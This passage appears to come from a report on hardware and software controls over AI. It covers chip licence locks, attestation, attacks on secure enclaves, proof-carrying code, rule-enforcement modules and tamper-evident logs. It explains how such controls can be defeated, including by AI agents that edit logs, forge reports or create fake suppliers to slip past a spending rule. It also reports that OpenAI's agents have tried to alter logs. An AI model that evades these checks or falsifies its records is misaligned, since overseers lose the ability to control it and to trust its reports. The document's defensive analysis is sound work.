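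5. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the logic halts until another licence arrives.

The block's logic can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If even a few of these switches stop, the chip's results are wrong. An attacker can't just remove the block, because the switch is part of it, and the designer can make cutting into the lock riskier by placing its transistors right beside the switch's. Scanning the chip doesn't help much either, because the block contains only a public key and no secret to steal.

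The blocks take up little space. The largest part is the circuit that checks signatures with ECDSA, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. Engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

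Fitting the blocks into a working layout may be harder than finding room for them, and Petrie expects they could complicate the layout stage of chip design.

An old licence would work again if a block generated the same nonce twice. To show that this is very unlikely, Petrie estimates how many licences the authoriser will have issued after five years. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, and gives the total as 36 trillion. These figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, and 36 trillion would require about 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵ with the larger total and 10⁻²⁶ with the smaller.

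A faulty or sabotaged random-number generator is a more realistic danger. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in each block. Some blocks could use a serial number followed by a counter instead of random numbers, which takes one antifuse per licence, or about 2,000 for daily licences over five years.

### Why many locks favour the defender

On a chip with thousands of locks, an attacker has to defeat every one without damaging the circuits next to it. In most security problems, the attacker usually needs to find only one way in. Suppose a technique defeats a lock 999 times in 1,000. A single lock would offer almost no protection, but if the chip has 10,000 locks and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

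Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That would take 100 million physical edits, at one per block. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which can cut and rejoin tiny wires, but most of these machines are too coarse for the features on current AI chips. A voltage glitch would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, and the designer can make them check their licences at random times so that one glitch doesn't affect them all.

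An attacker may not need to defeat every block. Petrie writes in one place that they would, but in another he speaks of disabling the majority. Which is right depends on whether a program can avoid the parts that are still locked. He proposes that auditors check the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path.

The calculation is also wrong if the blocks fail together. If ten thousand blocks use the same circuit, they all share any mistake in it, and exploiting that mistake through the ordinary inputs takes little more effort for all of them than for one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing designs. Some blocks could use other signature methods, and some could share a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser. A shared key reintroduces a secret that a probe might find, so each block should have its own key.

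### A lock without cryptography

Petrie's simplest variant would remain secure even if someone broke every cipher. The manufacturer sets 10,000 secret bits in each block at a trusted factory, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The nonce specifies 50 positions, and the licence is the list of bits at those positions.

Anyone who intercepts a licence learns up to 50 bits of the secret. Petrie allows for 100 licences in five years, assuming monthly licences and some restarts, which would expose at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An eavesdropper would then typically know 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ possibilities (about 34 million) would take 388 days, which matches Petrie's figure of about a year.

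That holds if the block keeps the same nonce until it gets the right answer. If it draws a new one after every wrong guess, some nonces will fall mostly on exposed positions. The attacker knows each bit with probability one half and otherwise has an even chance of guessing it, so they get each bit right with probability 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 bits right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or one in 1.8 million, and the attacker succeeds after about 20 days on average.

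A correct guess yields one licence for one block, so the attacker would have to repeat the work for other blocks on the chip. The weakness is also easy to fix. With 20,000 secret bits and 100 in each licence, the share exposed after 100 licences is still half, but the average time to guess a licence rises to about 100,000 years.

### How the licences can fail

The authoriser's private key is the weakest point in the signature-based design. A thief who had it could license every chip indefinitely, and someone who destroyed every copy would switch all the chips off permanently. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, keeping the keys in hardened devices and using different keys for different batches of chips. Encrypted backups in several countries protect against destruction, but each backup is one more thing to steal. This makes joint signatures more important,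 because a thief would have to rob several parties.

An insider could add a way round the blocks during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips. Sampling works well against widespread sabotage. If one chip in a hundred is altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If one in a thousand is altered, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. They also have to recognise the alteration among 80 billion transistors.

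If the connection to the authoriser fails, lawful users run out of allowance. Petrie would make licences last for days and have a backup route ready, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. A long licence also gives more time to anyone who has seized a running data centre, whether a person or an AI system. A thief who unplugs the chips gains no extra time, because the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. For the same reason, no chip can work after an ordinary power cut until new licences arrive.

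Even sending out the nonces is awkward for a data centre that is deliberately offline, because the owner may worry that someone could hide stolen data in them. Petrie estimates that they take up about ten kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each would take up 160 kilobytes.

Faulty blocks can also stop lawful use, and the risk grows with the number of blocks. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks will have a broken one. Petrie replies that chipmakers already use many ready-made circuit blocks and know how to keep them reliable. Chipmakers often deal with defects by switching off the faulty part of a chip and selling the rest. That would be risky here, since a chip that can work around a broken block might also work around a locked one.

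Even a perfect design would take years to have an effect, and chips already in data centres will never have the blocks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI. That is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. Ansari reports a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment.

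Petrie's paper presents a design and reports no manufactured chip. Ansari classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. FlexHEG depends on one guarantee processor, which a case can protect more thoroughly than the exposed blocks of an embedded off-switch, but embedded off-switches have no single point that a physical attacker can break. A manufacturer could use both, and Petrie lists secure cases among his defences. For treaties, Ansari would accept tamper evidence backed by inspections, as in nuclear monitoring, rather than wait for an unbreakable chip.

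### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

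This could matter a great deal for chip locks or not at all. Elliptic-curve signatures are among the older methods that the post-quantum standards will replace, so they could plausibly be affected, but the statement does not say that they are. "Weakness" could also refer to attacks of very different difficulty. Forging a typical elliptic-curve signature should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still be impractical, but a large company could carry out one that needed 2⁶⁰.

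If forging licences became practical, Petrie's main design would fail on every chip at once. All 10,000 blocks would accept the forged licences, so an attacker would not have to defeat them individually. Manufacturers could not repair the chips, because the signature method and public key are part of the circuit. Manufacturers can update a firmware lock, but if its secure boot used the same broken signature method, an owner could sign firmware that needs no licence. A flexHEG processor would be similarly vulnerable to forged updates, and nobody could trust its signed statements about past work.

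Petrie's advice to mix designs looks better after the announcement, because forged elliptic-curve licences would unlock only some of the logic on a chip that also had post-quantum blocks and blocks without cryptography. He gives no transistor count for a post-quantum block, so the 0.5 per cent figure may not hold for a mixed chip. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but a chipmaker cannot change a method once it is wired into a chip.

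### The dispute over kill switches in chips

The best-known objection to this approach is NVIDIA's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) links the post to a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in the company's chips. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its technical argument still deserves an answer.

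NVIDIA argues in a post that a remote kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its GPUs run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres, so anyone who stole control of the switch could do great harm. The post cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

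The first point partly applies to embedded off-switches, because their thousands of blocks protect against someone who attacks the chip but not against someone who controls the licences. Joint signatures reduce that risk but don't eliminate it. The complaint about secret backdoors is weaker against flexHEG, because its designers want to publish everything and let owners review what leaves the chip. The parking-brake comparison is a fair description of a licence. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should hold such a control, which is partly a question of legal authority.

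Petrie and colleagues propose giving owners some protection against abuse by having a flexHEG chip accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them. The chip could also let its owner return at any time to a permanent set of minimal rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. The signing parties then could not tighten the rules without limit, but they also could not shut the chip down completely in an emergency, because an owner, or an AI system in control of the machine, could switch to the minimal rules.

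Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, say they aren't asking for a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends location checks that time how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a known server. These checks locate the chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update, and the chip keeps working wherever it is. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA's remark that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. But NVIDIA was referring to "optional" features, and a check required by law would not be optional.

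### Where the legislation stands

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the bill told the Department of Commerce to consider further mechanisms, including kill switches and reduced performance. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

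*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, is narrower. It requires a way to verify whether exported chips have reached forbidden destinations, and it accepts on-site audits as well as electronic checks. It does not direct the government to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs changes to hardware. Manufacturers would remain free to build a kill switch, although the Action Fund describes such wording as a ban. The amendment also allows a rule requiring companies to report evidence of tampering, and it orders later studies of stronger protections and what it would cost to defeat them.

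In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. The company has since moved publicly toward tracking and will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

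The Chip Security Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the act had changed very little in the negotiations. If the final version resembles the June text, it will help officials detect chips that have been diverted, but it won't make those chips stop working.

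## Making each component check the one before it

A lock in a chip controls whether the chip runs, but an unlocked chip can still run the wrong software. People who rely on a safeguard need to know that the program running is the one they approved. The program's own report is not enough, because an altered program can report that it is unaltered. Engineers therefore build a chain of checks that begins when the computer is switched on.

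### Measured start-up

A computer starts in stages. Code built into the hardware starts a small program called the boot loader, which starts the operating system, which starts the applications. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it. It sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only ask the chip to fold in another hash:

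new = H(old, H(component))

H is the hash function, and "old" is the value already in the register. The register returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts. Here each component checks the one after it, whereas in the payment example a second program checked the payment program. In both cases, each check has to finish before the component it checks can act.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose that each component has a two-digit hash. To fold one in, the chip multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The boot loader's hash is 41, the operating system's is 17 and the payment program's is 58. The register starts at 0:

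- Boot loader: 31 × 0 + 41 = 41
- Operating system: 31 × 41 + 17 = 1,288, which leaves 27
- Payment program: 31 × 27 + 58 = 895, which leaves 22

Now someone changes one byte of the operating system, and its hash becomes 80. The second value becomes 90 and the final value becomes 35, even though the payment program is unchanged. The altered operating system cannot hide the change, because the boot loader recorded the hash before the operating system ran.

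This toy hash is easy to cheat. After changing the operating system, an attacker could work backwards to find that a payment program with the hash 45 brings the final value back to 22. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find such a program by trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Nothing checks the first link. Someone who alters the code that takes the first measurement can make it send the chip any hashes they choose, so manufacturers try to put that code where software cannot change it. A measured start-up also does not by itself stop an altered machine from starting, and the wrong value reveals the change only when somebody compares it with the right one.

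### Attestation

Attestation lets another computer make that comparison. Suppose a company keeps the bank password on a separate key server, and the payment machine has to ask for it each morning:

1. The key server sends the machine a nonce.
2. The machine's TPM signs the nonce and the register value with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The key server checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the value with the approved one.
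4. If the value is 22, the server sends the password, encrypted so that only this machine can read it. If the value is 35, it sends nothing and can also tell the network to refuse the machine's connections.

The altered machine may keep running, but it can't pay anyone. An agent controlling the machine could not reverse the refusal, because a computer outside the agent's control made the decision.

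Legitimate updates also change the register value. If the company allows four versions of each of the three components, there are 4³ = 64 acceptable values. In practice, the machine usually also sends a list of the individual hashes, and the server recalculates the register value from that list. If the list is false, the result won't match the register. Someone still has to keep the approved hashes up to date, or a routine update will lock out a healthy machine.

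Attestation has a more basic limit. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one commercial version, states that attestation proves what code was loaded, but not that the code is correct. If an attacker exploits a bug in the payment program an hour after start-up, the register still reads 22. The hash of an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can confirm that this is the approved model, but it does not show how the model will behave.

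Even when the report is correct, a client can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and described in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected systems in use, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp. In the payment example, the key server might check a healthy machine and give the password to an altered one.

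### Attacks on secure enclaves

Cloud companies offer attestation as part of a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the company running the server should not be able to read it. The enclave can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way, and NVIDIA sells a related protection for GPUs.

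In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge a report that software ran in an enclave when it didn't. The researchers used such keys to run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs with no enclave protection. WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before, worked only against an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

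In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper attack and showed that the Intel and AMD enclaves lack a guarantee called freshness. The processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so an old value can pass for a new one. A nonce prevents the same problem in signed permissions. On Intel TDX, the researchers could forge attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device used in the attack costs less than $200, and the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's product.

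Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. They also acknowledged DDRop, but said it falls outside their threat models (the attacks a product is meant to withstand) because it requires physical access. A simple software patch cannot fix DDRop. *TEE Anchor* (2026) judges it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. An earlier Intel design resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

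Under this threat model, a customer who buys an enclave to avoid trusting the cloud company's software must still trust whoever houses the server not to attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that the two are usually the same company.

Vendors do repair flaws that attackers can exploit with software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers. AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Customers need to know whether a server has the update, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that some AMD servers could falsely report that their firmware was current.

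An AI agent that can act only through software would have to persuade someone to fit a device inside a server. The software flaws therefore matter more when the agent is the adversary, and an operator can install the updates for them. Physical attacks matter more when the adversary owns the data centre, as a state might. A state that had promised not to train a forbidden model could forge reports from its own data centre, so other states would need inspectors as well as attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine should also endorse it, since outsiders would struggle to enter a guarded data centre. That would help against intruders but not against the organisation itself. AMD's reports also depend on elliptic-curve signatures, which may or may not be affected by the cryptography announcement of December 2026.

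### Proof-carrying code

A hash ties approval to one exact version of a program, so someone has to review every new version, which is becoming impractical. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months. An alternative is to approve a rule once and accept any program that comes with a proof that it obeys the rule.

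The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The owner of a machine publishes a rule in a formal language, and whoever writes a program for the machine supplies a mathematical proof that the program follows the rule. Before running the program, the machine passes the proof to a proof checker, a short program that tests each step, so nobody has to trust the author. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

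Suppose the rule is that a day's payments never total more than $500. The program sets a running total to zero each morning. It pays an invoice only if the total plus the invoice comes to $500 or less, and then adds the invoice to the total. The proof has two steps:

1. At the start of the day the total is $0, which is within the limit.
2. If the total is within the limit before a payment, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program has just checked.

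Therefore, no sequence of invoices can take the total past $500, while testing could have covered only some of the sequences. If someone deletes the check from the program, the second step of the proof no longer follows, so the proof checker rejects the program.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A checker that short comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can test a reference monitor completely. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Splitting the problem into two 20-step proofs would leave 2 × 2²⁰, or about two million.

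Large neural networks are too messy for this kind of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would use a network to discover a method, translate the method into ordinary code, and prove things about the code. The translation is the least developed part of their plan. Training is also a problem, because chips that are supposed to run only proven code would have to run a network that nobody has proved safe.

### Provable contracts

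Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical actions through provable contracts, in which secure hardware performs an action only if given evidence that it obeys a formal rule. The evidence may be a proof, a digital signature or both. A "meta-contract" governs changes to the rules, for example by requiring a certain vote. They propose putting these contracts on drones, GPUs, chip factories and DNA synthesizers, so that someone planning an attack with an engineered virus would be blocked at every stage.

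Omohundro described a simple version for DNA synthesizers in the discussion of a critical essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Laboratories can buy these machines for a few thousand dollars, and he said that many have no control over what they make. With a contract in place, a request from a laboratory's AI agent might go like this:

1. A biosafety committee reviews a DNA sequence and signs its hash.
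2. The agent sends the sequence and the signature to the synthesizer.
3. A secure chip in the synthesizer hashes the sequence it has received and checks the signature against that hash.
4. If they match, the chip enables the parts that make DNA.
5. If the agent has changed even one letter since the review, the hash is different, the signature does not fit and the machine makes nothing.

If someone opened the case to bypass the chip, sensors would make the chip erase its keys. As with AI chips, erasing them stops the machine only if it needs the keys to run.

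This design guarantees that the machine makes only what the committee has signed. It requires no proof about biology, and the committee can make mistakes. The 2023 paper proposes a stricter rule that would stop synthesizers from operating without "a proof of safety".

The paper lists the hardware itself as an open problem. Ideally there would be a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, and sensors whose readings everyone could rely on.

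Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, any precisely stated safety property either has a proof or can be violated, and a capable adversary may find the violation. This argument is correct, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find. The argument also doesn't cover properties that nobody has stated precisely.

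### The Governable AI framework

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines a start-up chain with a rule checker. It assumes that the AI has full knowledge of the system, plans perfectly and aims to cause a catastrophe. In the main example, the AI drives a car but has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends commands to a separate computer, where a "rule enforcement module" either passes each command on or replaces it with a safe one, which may be to do nothing. The computer loads the module only if the module has a valid signature, and the module accepts only signed rules. The signing machines stay offline and are switched off between uses.

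The framework has three assumptions:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- People can write rules that keep the system acceptably safe if they are fully enforced.

In the proof, a valid signature means that the module now running is genuine and that its rules are the ones people signed. The genuine module corrects every command according to those rules. By the third assumption, every corrected command is acceptable, so the car receives only acceptable commands whatever the AI sends.

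Most of the safety in this conclusion comes from the third assumption. The proof adds that an AI cannot replace the module or the rules by tampering with software. It assumes that the module's code is correct, and it does not cover an AI that bypasses the module, which Wang and colleagues address in a separate, informal argument about the operating system.

The example rules show how much depends on the third assumption. To apply the rule to brake for obstacles, the module has to detect them, and recognising an obstacle in a camera image usually requires AI. A radar that measures distance is easier to trust but may miss some hazards. Replacing a bad command with no command isn't always safe either, because a car at motorway speed can't safely go without commands for long.

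The framework's claims about cryptography also need qualifying. Wang and colleagues write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break it only by trying every key. They calculate that eight billion people, each with a 128-core processor, would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to find a 256-bit key. But they also recommend elliptic-curve signatures, which could be forged in 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 3.5 billion years at the same speed. That is still far out of reach, but a more intelligent attacker would be more likely to find a faster method.

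The experiments were small. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes on square grids, with ten random maps of each size:

| Grid | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model to try again. This shows that a rule checker can correct an AI that makes mistakes, but the model was not trying to defeat the checker. In separate tests, the Linux operating system refused to load a module that the researchers had altered. It also blocked another program from opening the port for the car's controls.

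### Can anyone prove that a physical system is safe?

Dickson argues in an essay that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the world. Replying at length in the discussion below it, Omohundro defends narrower claims than the 2023 paper makes, so the two agree about more than the essay suggests.

Much of the argument is about specification. One participant pointed out that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect. Omohundro replied that he mainly wants proofs for "much more mundane things". He would prove that the database has no such bug, and then it would not matter what requests the other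 program sent. This answer is coherent, but it requires replacing much of the world's software, which he expects to happen only after large AI-powered attacks have begun.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover would not cause it to fail. But about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40 per cent. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

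Omohundro replied that people build reliable bridges without simulating every atom. Engineers have tested design rules, and a computer can prove that a design follows them. Anyone can then check the proof without trusting the designer. Another participant objected that the rules work because bridge builders want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. A proof that a design follows the rules is therefore useful against careless or dishonest engineers, but much weaker against an AI searching for gaps in the rules.

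He also accepted that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, and said they should instead establish an upper limit on the probability of failure. That limit depends on the proof's assumptions. A ship's second generator, for instance, adds little protection if the same bad fuel can stop both.

A further objection is that the hardware may not match the proof. Dickson asks how the owner of a synthesizer would know that the machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing faults. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. Omohundro himself brought up Rowhammer, an attack in which repeatedly using some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. He said that attackers were winning against defenders, and he wants a formal model of the electronics so that designers can rule out such effects. A proof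 about the software in an enclave would normally assume that memory returns the last value written to it, but the more recent DDRop attack made this false on the machines it targeted.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof of safety doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model used in the proof matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. This seems right for a claim such as "this DNA is harmless", where the model would have to include human biology. The argument is weaker for a claim such as "this machine makes nothing without a signature", where the model covers a single device that inspectors can examine.

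### Cheaper proofs

The effort of proving systems correct used to be one of the best practical arguments against this approach. People had done it for complete systems, including seL4, a small operating-system core. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, components of this kind withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But Ammann notes that the effort rose steeply with the size of the system. One team, whose 2023 paper came up in the discussion of Dickson's essay, needed seven and a half hours of computing to verify a circuit for dividing numbers, which is only a small part of a chip.

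In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, producing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Proving that a firewall or a payment program obeys a given rule involves more tedious detail and fewer new ideas, but AI should make that much easier too. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving, but doubted that it would soon help with modelling the world or deciding what to prove. Success in pure mathematics is little evidence on that point, because the statement to be proved is usually already precise.

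Suppose a company limits each supplier to $500 a day, and an AI writes a payment program with a flawless proof that it obeys this rule. An agent that can add suppliers to the list could still invent a hundred of them and pay out $50,000 in a day. The program would pass the proof checker because no supplier receives more than $500. The company could ask an AI to write better rules, but a person would still have to decide whether the rules match what the company intends. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in these specifications and the assumptions around them as proving gets easier, and wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

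### ARIA's change of direction

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that set out to build the "gatekeeper" described earlier. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, said he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities he wanted would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems.

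The revised plan of May 2026 says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme had also assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events have proved this wrong. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally capable model without one. These are reasons to doubt that the world will adopt gatekeepers, but they don't show whether one would work.

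The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure, as an early demonstration. Some of the gatekeeper remains in the plans for later work. One possible design has a main controller, a monitor that watches it and a backup controller, with a proof that the three together stay within set limits.

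A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and also to attack such components. Attacks can reveal a gap between the real system and the model used in the proof.

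## Keeping a record that reveals edits

A signature check or a proof can stop a forbidden action before it happens, but investigators need a log, a list of events in order, to find out what an agent has done. Circuit breakers often need a log too. The breaker in the payment example freezes the account after twenty transfers in a minute, so it has to count them. If it counts lines in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can make 38 transfers in a minute, delete half the lines and stay under the limit. OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter logs.

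### From a plain log to one that outsiders can check

The simplest log is a text file with one line per event. Anyone who can write to the file can change a recorded payment from $5,000 to $50, delete the line or add a false one, and the file will look as orderly as before.

A hash-chained log applies the TPM's method to events and stores the running value beside each entry. With the same toy hash as before (31 times the old value plus the new hash, then the remainder after dividing by 97), three payments with the hashes 12, 45 and 70 give running values of 12, 29 and 96. If the agent changes the second payment from $5,000 to $50, its hash becomes 21 and the second running value should be 5, but the stored value is still 29, which reveals the edit.

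Software can overwrite a log file, unlike a TPM's register. An agent with write access can therefore change an entry and recalculate the later hashes so that the log still looks consistent. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain against a weaker attacker who did not recalculate the hashes. They edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the chain exposed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because, in their design, each entry holds the hash of the one before it, and no entry follows the last one. An attacker who recalculated the hashes could have hidden all ten edits.

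To fix this, the logging program signs the latest value and the number of entries every minute and sends them to a witness the agent can't influence, such as the bank or an outside auditor. If the agent then rewrites the log, the new final value is 31, which doesn't match the auditor's copy of 96. Edits to entries written since the last copy was sent can still go unnoticed, as can entries that were false from the start.

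Methods for revealing edits to records are older than AI agents. In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed ways to certify when someone created or last changed a document. Their schemes keep the contents private and are meant to prevent back-dating even if the time-stamping service colludes. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, by Just, later described a collusion attack on their work, which is a reason to use more than one witness.

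Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out the principle behind such schemes. To show that a document existed before some moment, its owner has to cause an event that others can observe, such as publishing the document's hash. To show that it was written after some moment, the document has to contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. For example, a log entry that contains a random nonce must have been written after the nonce was generated.

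A machine that is often offline can't send out a copy every minute. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect its older entries with a key that keeps changing. The machine uses the key to calculate a code for each entry, puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds Tuesday's key but can't work backwards to Monday's, so they can't read Monday's entries or change them without leaving a sign. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey warned that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The method therefore suits a machine that an agent might take over later, but not one that the agent controls from the start.

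### Hash trees

Checking one old entry in a chain means recalculating every value after it. In a log of a billion entries, that is half a billion hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the check much shorter. For a log with four entries, the program builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each entry, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes them in pairs, giving *ab* and *cd*.
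3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get a single value, the root, which it signs and sends to the witnesses.

The tree allows two kinds of proof. The first shows that an entry is present. To prove that the third payment is in the log, the program supplies the payment and the hashes *d* and *ab*. The auditor hashes the payment to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, combines that with *ab*, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

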